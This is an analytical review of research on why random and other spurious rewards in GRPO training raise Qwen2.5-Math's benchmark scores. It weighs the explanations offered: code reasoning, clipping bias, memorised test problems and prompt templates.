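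*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) varies the training questions used with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math improved when it trained on mathematics problems. When it trained on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC. Few of those prompts would lead a model to solve a mathematics problem in Python, so the result fits the idea that random rewards strengthen a habit only if it appears during training. But the prompts also give the model little chance to practise finishing or recalling mathematical answers, so the result doesn't show that code in particular explains the difference.

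### Rewarding answers that don't repeat themselves

Since answers with code seldom get stuck in a loop, Shao and colleagues tested whether discouraging loops would be enough to raise the score. An answer earned 0 if any string appeared in it more than ten times, and 1 otherwise. (The rule must have some minimum length for the string, because almost any answer contains the letter "e" more than ten times, but they don't give one.)

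This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC. Other models improved very little or got worse. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct or uses Python, so the gains support the view that repetition was part of the original problem.

The results with the no-repetition reward don't show that repetition matters rather than code, because the two are linked. If answers with code rarely loop, rewarding either code or the absence of loops favours both. Shao and colleagues don't report the share of answers that contain code in these runs. A reward that required both no repetition and no Python would help separate the two effects.

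A simpler check would be to count the looping answers before and after adding the fixed Python sentence. If most of the 75 extra correct answers came from problems on which the model had previously looped, code would mainly be helping the model finish. Code would still be a cause of the higher score, but the model would not need to be especially good at simulating programs.

### Leaked problems and later tests

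Better controls of this kind would not rule out that the model had seen the test problems, which is the main explanation *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives for the model's gains on MATH-500. If the training data included Python solutions to some of these problems, an answer that begins with Python would look more like the training text. The fixed sentence could then raise the score by making a memorized answer easier to reproduce. Forced code could therefore help whether the model is calculating or remembering.

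Repeating the opening-sentence test on problems written after the model's release would be more informative. The compound-reward experiments included AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models in the study. But each year's AIME set has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences under about two points may not be meaningful.

No published replication of these training experiments seems to have blocked code during generation or run the programs the model wrote. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, still treats the cause of the gains as an open question, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

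The closest work on running the code concerns other models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared the outputs that models such as Qwen-3.5-9B wrote for their programs with what the programs returned. In one case, a model had a formula backwards and its code would have given about 4.63, but the output it wrote matched the correct multiple-choice option, so it got credit. In another, the program returned the correct value, 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the model reported 1.5 × 10⁶. These selected examples don't show how often such mismatches happen, but they show that a correct answer below a program may not have come from running it.

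*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that could use a real interpreter and found that 39.4% of correct answers included at least one piece of code that failed to execute. Checking only whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B's programs run would therefore not be enough. It would be more useful to compare the output the model wrote, the output its program actually produces, and the final answer.

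## Comparison with other models

Language models differ in how often and how well they write code, so training several of them with the same rewards can test whether extra code explains the gains. If it does, a model that never writes code shouldn't gain from spurious rewards, and a model that does worse with code should gain by writing less of it. Shao and colleagues trained eight models besides the two Qwen2.5-Math models. One of the eight contradicted the first prediction, and another closely matched the second.

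The table below gives code shares and accuracies on MATH-500 before training, with the Qwen2.5-Math models at the top for comparison.

| Model | Code share | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% |
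| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Only the Qwen2.5-Math models did better with code than without it, although Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT gave very few prose answers to compare. Qwen2.5-7B's 61.5% accuracy in prose is based on 24 correct answers out of 39, so chance alone could move it by about 15 points either way.

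The effect of training depended heavily on the model family. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models gained substantially only from ground-truth rewards, and the Llama models improved little or got worse under spurious ones. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need very little supervision: rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test questions, and training on a single example. Both worked well on the Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others.

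Qwen2.5-1.5B is hard to reconcile with the code explanation. It wrote no code before or after training, yet it improved even when the rewards were for wrong answers. Its starting score was only 3.0%, so training may mostly have taught it to finish its answers in a form the checker accepts.

### Gains from giving up code

Qwen2.5-7B wrote less code when Shao and colleagues trained it with ground-truth, majority-vote or incorrect-label rewards, and its accuracy rose. Problems on which it switched from code to prose supplied 93.9% of an average gain of 30.6 points. Problems that it answered in prose both times supplied another 5.9%, and problems that it answered in code both times supplied almost nothing. (The average covers only the rewards that changed the model's strategy, which apparently excludes the format and random rewards.)

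As with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the contribution score includes more than the effect of switching. If every answer had moved to prose and accuracy in prose had stayed at 61.5%, the model would have gained 19.9 points. The other 11 or so points must have come from better answers, unless the model was already more accurate in prose than its 39 original prose answers suggest.

OLMo2-7B-SFT stopped using code only under the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards, so spurious rewards did not reliably stop a model from using code when code lowered its performance.

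A footnote in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes similar behavior in Essential AI's Rnj-1 Instruct, which wrote code even in answer to ordinary chat requests. In the institute's tests, which don't run code for such tasks, it scored 16.1% on AIME 2025, compared with the 43.3% its developers reported. The lack of a code interpreter may not explain the whole difference, because Rnj-1 also scored below its published results on coding tests.

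### How a reward can select a style

Shao and colleagues conclude that training moves each model towards whichever way of reasoning it is better at. For a reward based on correctness, this follows from how GRPO works. Suppose that all questions are equally hard, that a model gets a fraction $p$ of its answers right overall, and that it gets a fraction $p_s$ right in a given style. In a large group, an answer in that style has an average advantage of about

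$$\frac{p_s - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

With the accuracies in the table, Qwen2.5-7B's prose answers would get about +0.40 on average and its code answers −0.03. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prose answers would get −0.43 and its code answers +0.23. The same reward therefore pushes Qwen2.5-7B towards prose and Qwen2.5-Math-7B towards code. The numbers are only illustrative because the accuracies come from MATH-500, not the training questions.

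With random rewards, both averages are zero for both models, so the reward can't select the better style. Some other part of the training would have to favour one style regardless of its accuracy. Shao and colleagues propose clipping, which they think reinforces whatever the model is already likely to do, but other researchers dispute this.

If random rewards strengthen a model's usual way of reasoning, they should help only when that way works well. It does for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Qwen2.5-7B's usual way of reasoning was the worse one. Random rewards were less reliable on the general Qwen2.5 models, and they are not among the rewards that reduced the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that used code. The comparison therefore fits a weaker version of elicitation, in which random rewards amplify what a model usually does and Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefits by luck.

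The effect of the incorrect-label reward is harder to explain, because Qwen2.5-7B moved from code to prose even though it received no credit for correct answers. Perhaps its programs often ended without a final answer that the checker could extract, so they would have earned nothing under any label. But the format reward also requires a boxed answer, and it did not reduce the share of responses containing code, perhaps because a model can satisfy it by keeping its program and adding a box.

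### Differences other than code

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of code, because the models differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. The Qwen models can reproduce many more MATH-500 problems from memory than Llama3.1-8B can. They are also better at mathematics than the OLMo2 models, so training has more ability to bring out. Shao and colleagues also gave the Qwen2.5-Math models their official system prompt but gave the other models none, so a low starting score may partly reflect a prompt that didn't suit the model.

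The two most closely related models in the table are Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics model built from it. The mathematics model is 21 points more accurate with code but 33.5 points less accurate without it, which is surprising after training on a trillion extra tokens of mathematics. If it had matched Qwen2.5-7B's 61.5% accuracy without code, it would have been no more accurate with code than without.

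Broken answers are a better explanation for the drop in the prose score, since the Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating themselves. The extra training is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at mathematical reasoning in prose. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the prompts differed and the parent's prose score is based on those 39 answers.

### Small models trained on known data

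Nobody outside the Qwen team can inspect Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but researchers can train smaller models on data they choose. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, did this with models of 150 million and one billion parameters. Besides general mathematical text, they used three sets of worked problems whose formats are easy to tell apart:

- TinyGSM, with 12.3 million solutions written as short Python functions
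- OpenMathInstruct1, with 1.8 million solutions in a different code format
- OpenMathInstruct2, with 14 million solutions in prose

They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. Their main runs used PPO. Within the first pass through the questions, a 150-million-parameter model that had already been trained on all three datasets was answering almost entirely in TinyGSM's format. Its accuracy also rose fastest during that pass.

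A model could converge on a format that was initially less common or less accurate than another. In one 150-million-parameter model, 62% of answers initially followed OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% followed TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's became dominant within the first pass. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the new model started with similar proportions and was still more accurate in TinyGSM's format, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format and finished with a lower score than the first model.

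Model size also affected which format became dominant. The billion-parameter models shifted towards prose when their data included it, even in one case where prose was the rarest format at the start and TinyGSM's format was more accurate. When the prose dataset was left out, a model of this size shifted to OpenMathInstruct1's code format. GRPO also tended to produce a single dominant format, but its runs were less stable, and accuracy often collapsed temporarily.

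These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make one pretraining format dominate very quickly, much as the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that used code jumped within 15 steps. They also weaken the claim that training reliably finds the better style. Most of the small models settled on their most accurate format, but training sometimes failed to find it even with a reward for correct answers.

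*Echo Chamber* is less informative about code reasoning. Zhao and colleagues ran the programs to get the answers, so a small model could write correct code and leave the arithmetic to the interpreter, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B has to predict the output. They also used only correct rewards in these runs, so the results don't show whether random rewards would make one format take over.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on TinyGSM alone, so it had learned only one answer format. Its accuracy still rose as its answers followed TinyGSM's conventions more consistently, including the type of quotation mark around the comments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy also rose within a single style on problems that never involved code.

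### Random rewards on a distilled Llama and QwQ

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that a model's strength on the training questions matters more than its family. They trained several models with coin-flip rewards, mostly on the DeepScaleR questions that Shao and colleagues used. One was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1 reasoning model. Without clipping, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became unstable and the score dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping.

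A random reward raised the score of a model from outside the Qwen family by 11 points, but it is less clear whether better reasoning caused the rise. Models of this kind write long answers, and Chen and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens in the run with clipping. Training could have raised the score by shortening the answers so that more of them finished within the limit.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on past AIME problems, which are harder. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated with little improvement over 20 passes through the data, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B gained steadily in the early passes. Chen and colleagues count QwQ as a separate family, but it also comes from the Qwen team, so it adds little evidence about models from elsewhere.

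To explain why stronger models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculate how much credit random rewards take away from correct answers. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right, the expected loss (before dividing by the standard deviation) is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are right and 3 when twelve are right. They take this to mean that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, which would fit the stronger model's smoother training curves. But the loss is also 3 when only four are right. More importantly, the formula only measures a loss, so it can't by itself explain why any model improves.

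The distilled Llama result doesn't rule out leakage either. Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the base Llama model and R1, the teacher used for distillation. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains. This suggests that leakage alone isn't enough to produce a gain, though the gain could still depend on it.

The difference between model families seems to shrink on newly generated calculation problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily under correct rewards but made at most marginal, unstable gains under random ones, and that Llama3.1-8B-Instruct behaved similarly. One would expect this if leaked problems explained much of Qwen's advantage on MATH-500.

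### Checkpoints of a single model

Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids many of the differences between model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied random rewards to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Ground-truth rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused data, the model solved 13.5% before reinforcement learning, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

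The eight runs behind that average varied widely, and the four that reached between 59.0% and 77.5% supplied most of the gain. The effect also varied across checkpoints. Of the twelve from this later stage, only three gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw little improvement from random rewards in the finished OLMo2-7B, although their test problems were also much harder. Random rewards produced large gains in OLMo-3-7B later in this stage, but their effect on the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B stayed weak throughout.

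In another experiment, two neighbouring checkpoints, one from before the change in data and one from after, trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' argument about how many answers are right can't explain that difference, since both checkpoints trained on the same answers.

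In the most revealing test, the researchers replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked final line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no real questions to practise on, so it can hardly have learned new mathematics, and the gain probably came from responding better to the instruction. Writing code is unlikely to have caused the gain, since the instruction doesn't call for any and the finished OLMo2-7B never wrote it on MATH-500.

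## How a random reward can favour an existing habit

Training with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write code more often, even though the rewards did not depend on whether an answer contained code. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the GRPO rule that removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far in an update. Clipping can make random rewards push the model in a particular direction, but it is less clear that this push favours common habits or explains the rise in accuracy.

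The model is right about half the time, so many of the rewarded answers are correct, but this doesn't explain the effect. The coin also comes up tails for correct answers, and GRPO penalises those just as much, so, as Shao and colleagues point out, if most rewarded answers are correct, most penalised ones are too.

The effect doesn't require a reward probability of exactly 0.5. Accuracy also improved when the model was trained with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001. In each case, it fluctuated for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points, though the time this took varied. With a probability of 0, the model learned nothing, as expected.

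### Why the updates should cancel out

Without clipping, each token contributes its answer's advantage multiplied by $\nabla\rho_t$, the change to the model's parameters that would make the token more likely. Because the coin flip is independent of the answer, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\,\nabla\rho_t] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho_t] = 0$$

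The average advantage is zero, so the average update is zero, but individual updates almost never are. If a fair coin decides each reward, all 16 answers to a question get the same reward only about once in 33,000 groups, so nearly every question moves the model in some direction. The code share might rise in one run and fall in another, but a consistent rise must have another cause.

### The push that clipping adds

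With clipping, GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \min\left(\rho_t \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is again the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. Shao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

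If the advantage is positive, the expression inside the sum becomes $\hat{A}\min(\rho_t, 1+\varepsilon)$, and making the token more likely increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. If the advantage is negative, the expression becomes $\hat{A}\max(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon)$, and making the token less likely increases the objective only until the ratio falls to $1-\varepsilon$.

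With random rewards, any token is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, whatever its current ratio. The average push therefore depends on which of the two pushes clipping has removed:

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Up | None | Up |
| Between the limits | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | None | Down | Down |

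To write this as a formula, let $\mu$ be the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage. Because advantages average zero, the negative ones contribute exactly $-\mu$. The average update is then

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}\begin{cases} \nabla\rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\nabla\rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

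For a fair coin and groups of 16, $\mu$ is about 0.48. Shao and colleagues call this average update the clipping bias. It can appear only after the first of the eight updates on each batch, because until then the model hasn't changed and every ratio is 1.

The bias always pushes the ratio back towards the range between the limits. The average objective under random rewards equals $-\mu$ times how far the ratio lies outside that range. Its maximum is zero, which a model achieves if it doesn't change at all. Clipping therefore penalizes changes to the model, and the formula has no term specific to Python or any other habit.

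The gain in the run with a reward probability of 0.001 is hard to explain if this push plays an important role. On average, only about one question in each batch of 64 would have had a rewarded answer. That makes $\mu$ about 0.004, some 125 times smaller than with a fair coin, yet the eventual gain was similar. Common optimisers rescale their steps, which could make up part of the difference. Shao and colleagues don't report how often clipping was active in that run.

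### From clipped tokens to common habits

To explain why common behaviour should grow, Shao and colleagues compare a likely token with an unlikely one. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of

$$0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$$

If a token is already very likely, its upper limit can be above 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the limit and clipping never pushes it down. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so a rise of less than half a percentage point can trigger a downward push. *Spurious Rewards* concludes that clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, which concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a system for training language models, had already linked clipping to reduced exploration when rewards are correct.

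The example ignores that the probabilities of all next tokens must add up to 1. Suppose the model has only two options, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. The less likely token has limits of 0.12 and 0.18. If the more likely token rises above 0.88, the less likely one falls below 0.12, and the bias pushes the less likely one back up. If the more likely token falls below 0.82, the less likely one exceeds 0.18, and the bias pushes the less likely one back down.

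These two pushes are equally strong. The common token's own lower limit adds a further push only when its probability falls below 0.68, a drop of 0.17, and its probability can rise by at most 0.15. For changes of up to 0.15 in either direction, then, clipping doesn't favour the common token. There could still be a net effect in a real model, because it chooses among many thousands of tokens and changing one probability affects others through shared parameters. But comparing the limits of two separate tokens isn't enough to establish that effect.

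The limits also reset with every batch, since the model samples new answers and their probabilities become the new reference values. A token that started at a probability of 0.02 and rose by the full 20% each time would pass 0.5 after 18 batches, so the narrow range around a rare token does little to limit its growth over 300 training steps.

Clipping acts on individual tokens, so its effect on a habit also depends on how the model chooses between code and prose. Only tokens with probabilities above about 0.83 are free of the upper limit. If the model made the choice at a single token, with a 65% chance of code, that token's upper limit would be 0.78, which its probability could reach. The model might instead be almost certain to use code on some questions and prose on others, in which case clipping could entrench both choices.

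The measurements support the conclusion better than the example does. When Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards and clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose, and so did the code share. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly constant. Clipping therefore seems to make the model's output more concentrated, though the example doesn't explain why.

### Training without clipping

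Shao and colleagues then tested whether the accuracy gain depended on clipping by removing it in three ways:

- They switched clipping off in the code that calculates the objective.
- They enlarged each update to use all 1,024 answers in the batch.
- They reduced each batch to 128 answers, enough for only one update.

With the last two changes, clipping stays in the code but never takes effect. With one update per batch, the model always learns from answers it has just sampled, so every ratio is 1.

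None of the runs without clipping reproduced the rise in accuracy and code share over about 650 steps. Across repeated runs with different random seeds, training with clipping produced consistent gains, while training without it produced no meaningful gain on average.

The results without clipping varied a lot, though, and some runs with clipping switched off in the objective still reached high accuracy. The researchers suggest that large random updates sometimes reinforce a useful pattern by accident, and they leave a systematic analysis to future work.

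The runs with altered batch sizes were steadier, but a flat accuracy curve in them is weak evidence that clipping is necessary. They made only one update per step, while the standard run made eight. In 650 steps they made 650 updates, about half the 1,200 that the standard run had made by step 150, when it had gained 15.6 points. The runs with repeated seeds lasted only 200 steps, so the versions with altered batch sizes made as many updates as the standard run makes in 25 steps. Using 1,024 answers per update also averages out more of the noise, so the model is less likely to drift into a better habit by luck.

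Switching clipping off in the objective is the fairest comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same. The runs without clipping suggest that it made the gains more reliable, but not that it is necessary for a gain.

Chen and colleagues got different results when they repeated this comparison in December 2025. They used the same training questions, learning rate, group size and clipping limits, and ran each version several times. Some of their runs with clipping lost accuracy, and runs without it often improved. They also did six runs at each of two tighter limits, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Some of these runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% whatever the limit. If clipping supplied the useful signal, tighter limits should have made the gains larger or more dependable.

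The reason for the disagreement is unclear. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the prompt, because they told the model to put its answer in a box and believe that the earlier experiments did not. But Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's official system prompt, which contains that instruction. The results also vary enough that a handful of runs could give different impressions by chance.

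Chen and colleagues also discuss *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), a blog post by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. The post's experiments used different training questions, one-fifth the learning rate and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, so they aren't a close replication either.

### How strong is the bias?

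Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that clipping can't supply a meaningful signal. They split the objective for an answer into a raw part, which ignores clipping, and a correction for tokens above the upper limit:

$$N_{\text{raw}} = \sum_t \rho_t \hat{A}, \qquad C^{+} = \sum_{t:\,\rho_t > 1+\varepsilon} (1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,\hat{A}$$

In their runs, clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%. In an answer of 4,096 tokens, that means about four tokens. Using this rate and the training settings, they calculate that

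$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|N_{\text{raw}}|}{\mathbb{E}|C^{+}|} \ge 17.15$$

The correction is therefore at most about 6% as large as the raw part. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from this that the bias is too small to carry a signal.

The ratio doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares average sizes and ignores signs. Under random rewards, the raw part is noise that is positive about as often as it is negative, so it largely cancels over many answers, while a small push that always goes the same way adds up. Over $n$ independent answers, the total noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ and the total push in proportion to $n$. A push 17 times smaller than the noise in each answer would match the noise after about $17^2$, or roughly 290, answers, and each batch contains 1,024.

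This is the most favourable case for clipping, since it assumes that the correction is as large as the bound permits and always acts in the same direction. The true correction could be much smaller or could partly cancel out. The bound also relies on a simplified model of training, which treats the learning rate for the network's parameters as a step size for the token probabilities. The calculation doesn't show whether the bias is strong enough to matter, so the repeated runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation.

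### Gains with more varied answers

Chen and colleagues give clipping a different role. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers and low when it concentrates on a few. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which agrees with Shao and colleagues' measurements of token probabilities. But accuracy could improve with or without clipping.

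Accuracy rose while the model's answers became more varied, which should not happen if random rewards help only by concentrating the model on its usual way of answering. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping controls entropy and stabilises training, and that lower entropy doesn't in itself improve performance. Their runs don't rule out the code explanation, because they tracked entropy and accuracy but not how often the model wrote code. A model could write code more often while varying the rest of its answer.

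Their theory also suggests how a habit could grow without clipping. For a choice between two options, they calculate that unclipped random updates lower entropy on average if the more common option has a probability below 0.824, and raise it otherwise. A 65% to 35% split between code and prose would tend to become more lopsided, although which one came to dominate would depend on chance. That could explain why some unclipped runs improve and others don't. An 85% to 15% split would tend to become more even, so clipping would have to reverse that trend for the habit to grow.

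Chen and colleagues explain the rise in accuracy with their calculation that random rewards take less credit away from correct answers when the model is strong. But the expected loss equals the credit that correct rewards would have given those answers, so random rewards remove all of that credit on average. A stronger model loses less only because correct rewards would have given its correct answers less credit.

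The argument better explains why some training curves are smoother. The variance of the loss is 1 when eight of the 16 answers are right, 0.75 when twelve are right and about 0.23 when fifteen are right. A stronger model should therefore fluctuate less, as Chen and colleagues observed, but smaller fluctuations around zero don't produce a gain of 20 points.

### From useful reasoning to likely behaviour

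Shao and colleagues have changed how they present their result. In the abstract of the June 2025 version, they hypothesised that training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations" from pretraining. They had already derived the clipping bias, but presented its role as a conjecture, mostly in an appendix.

In the February 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues discuss clipping first and introduce code reasoning as a case study of behaviour the model was already likely to produce. They removed the phrase about useful reasoning and added a warning that such gains don't reflect genuine improvement. In their summary for ICML, they recommend that other researchers run spurious rewards as a control to check how much of a gain depends on the reward.

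The change from "useful" to "likely" makes the claim more defensible. In the 2025 appendix, Shao and colleagues wrote both that clipping favours a model's most probable behaviour and that training amplifies whatever already correlates with correctness. Only the claim about probable behaviour could follow from clipping, because neither the random reward nor the clipping rule depends on whether an answer is correct.

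The newer wording is also more confident, since the researchers now write in the abstract that they "show" the clipping bias. "Show" is fair for the bias itself, which follows from the objective, but the link between the bias and the higher scores remains in dispute, as the runs by Chen and colleagues had shown two months earlier.

If clipping does amplify likely behaviour, it would strengthen the recitation of memorised solutions as well as code reasoning. When a model recites a memorised solution, it gives most tokens a probability close to 1, well above the 0.83 beyond which the upper clipping limit has no effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses the same clipped objective but attributes the gains to recall, partly because the model can complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words. Chen and colleagues also describe the clipping explanation as consistent with contamination.

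The two possibilities can overlap, because a memorised solution may contain Python. Training could have directly reinforced the answers to particular MATH-500 problems only if those problems were among the training questions. Otherwise it must have strengthened something more general, such as a tendency to choose the most likely next token. That tendency could help a model finish a routine calculation in code or reproduce a solution it had seen before.

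## Prompts, templates and the starting score

Shao and colleagues measured all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from a starting score of 49.4%, its score with one prompt. With other prompts, the model scores up to about 72% before reinforcement learning, slightly more than it reached after training with random rewards. Much of the 21-point gain from random rewards may therefore come from undoing the first prompt's harm, and the growth in code-style reasoning could be a side effect.

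### With and without the chat template

A chat template formats a question as part of a conversation. It begins with a system message of general instructions, puts the question in the user's turn, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts writing. Qwen2.5-Math's default system message tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in `\boxed{}`.

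Assistant models are trained on many conversations in this layout. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the Qwen base models were not trained on it, so a test that uses the template probably understates their ability. The study tested several models on MATH-500 with and without each model's official template. The scores below are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

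| Model | With template | Without template | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% | +21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% | +27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 72.8% | +0.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% | +4.8 |

Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 108 more questions correctly, while the two Qwen assistants' scores hardly changed. This is consistent with the base models doing badly because the template's layout is unfamiliar. Decoding matters much less. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and averaged the results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 48.8% with the template and 68.5% without it.

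The score of 50.6% is also close to the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues report, so their starting score is reproducible. That score is accurate, but it was measured under conditions that lower the model's performance.

After training with random rewards, the model scored 70.8% with the default prompt. It solved seven fewer problems than the untrained model did without a template, a difference that could easily be chance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that the model's apparent gains largely reflect adaptation to the template, though it also attributes much of the untrained score to memorised problems.

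The template probably interferes with solving unfamiliar problems as well as with recalling memorised ones. The study also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. Averaged over 16 samples, the model scored 5.8% with the template and 9.5% without. On AIME 2025, it scored 3.5% with the template and 6.9% without. The template reduced the number of correct answers by about 39% on LiveMathBench, compared with 29% on MATH-500. The LiveMathBench and AIME sets have only 100 and 30 problems, so their percentages are rough.

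### Five prompts, including placeholder Latin

Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts, each made up of a system message and a user message. The first was Qwen's default. The second came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier study of reinforcement learning on base models, and the third from Hochlehnert and colleagues' *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-evaluated published models under standard conditions. Shao and colleagues wrote the fourth, the "Math Problem" prompt. The fifth was "lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text.

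The table shows how often the model was right and how often the checker could extract a final answer. The last column divides the first percentage by the second to give the accuracy among extracted answers, assuming that responses with no extractable answer count as wrong.

| Prompt | Text around the question | Accuracy | Readable answers | Accuracy when readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Standard instruction in the system message | 49.4% | 78.9% | 62.6% |
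| Math Problem | The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Standard instruction after the question | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Sober | Standard instruction plus detailed format rules | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66.2% |
| Latin | Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

(Most of the readable shares don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 500, so they may come from more than one run, and the last column is approximate.)

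Readable formatting explains only part of the differences. The "Math Problem" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default but scored 6.4 points higher. The Sober prompt produced the most readable answers but came third in accuracy. If all the unreadable answers under the default prompt had been readable, and right as often as the others, the model would have scored 62.6%, still 6.2 points below its score with the Latin prompt. Nearly all of the unreadable answers would have to contain the right result for the score to get close to 70%, but *One Training Example* found that a more lenient judge hardly changed the model's score.

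The position of an instruction can matter as much as its content. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt contains the same sentence as the default prompt, about reasoning step by step and boxing the answer, but puts it after the question and uses "You are a helpful Assistant" as the system message. Switching to this prompt raised the score by 13.8 points, the same gain as 300 steps of training with the format reward.

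The Latin prompt contains no instructions or mathematics, yet it added 19.4 points, about nine-tenths of the gain from random rewards. In a follow-up post, Shao and colleagues ask whether this is "a feature or a bug". Other randomly chosen prompts did not always help, so the 68.8% score partly reflects finding a passage that worked. The higher score without a template doesn't depend on searching for a prompt.

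### The code share under other prompts

The Latin also did better than making the model begin with a sentence about Python, which gave 64.4%. Shao and colleagues report accuracy and readability for each prompt, but not how often the model wrote code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* mentions that the Qwen models' answers without a template included valid Python, which was never executed, but it doesn't give a percentage either. So the models can write code without the template, but it isn't clear whether removing it makes this more or less common.

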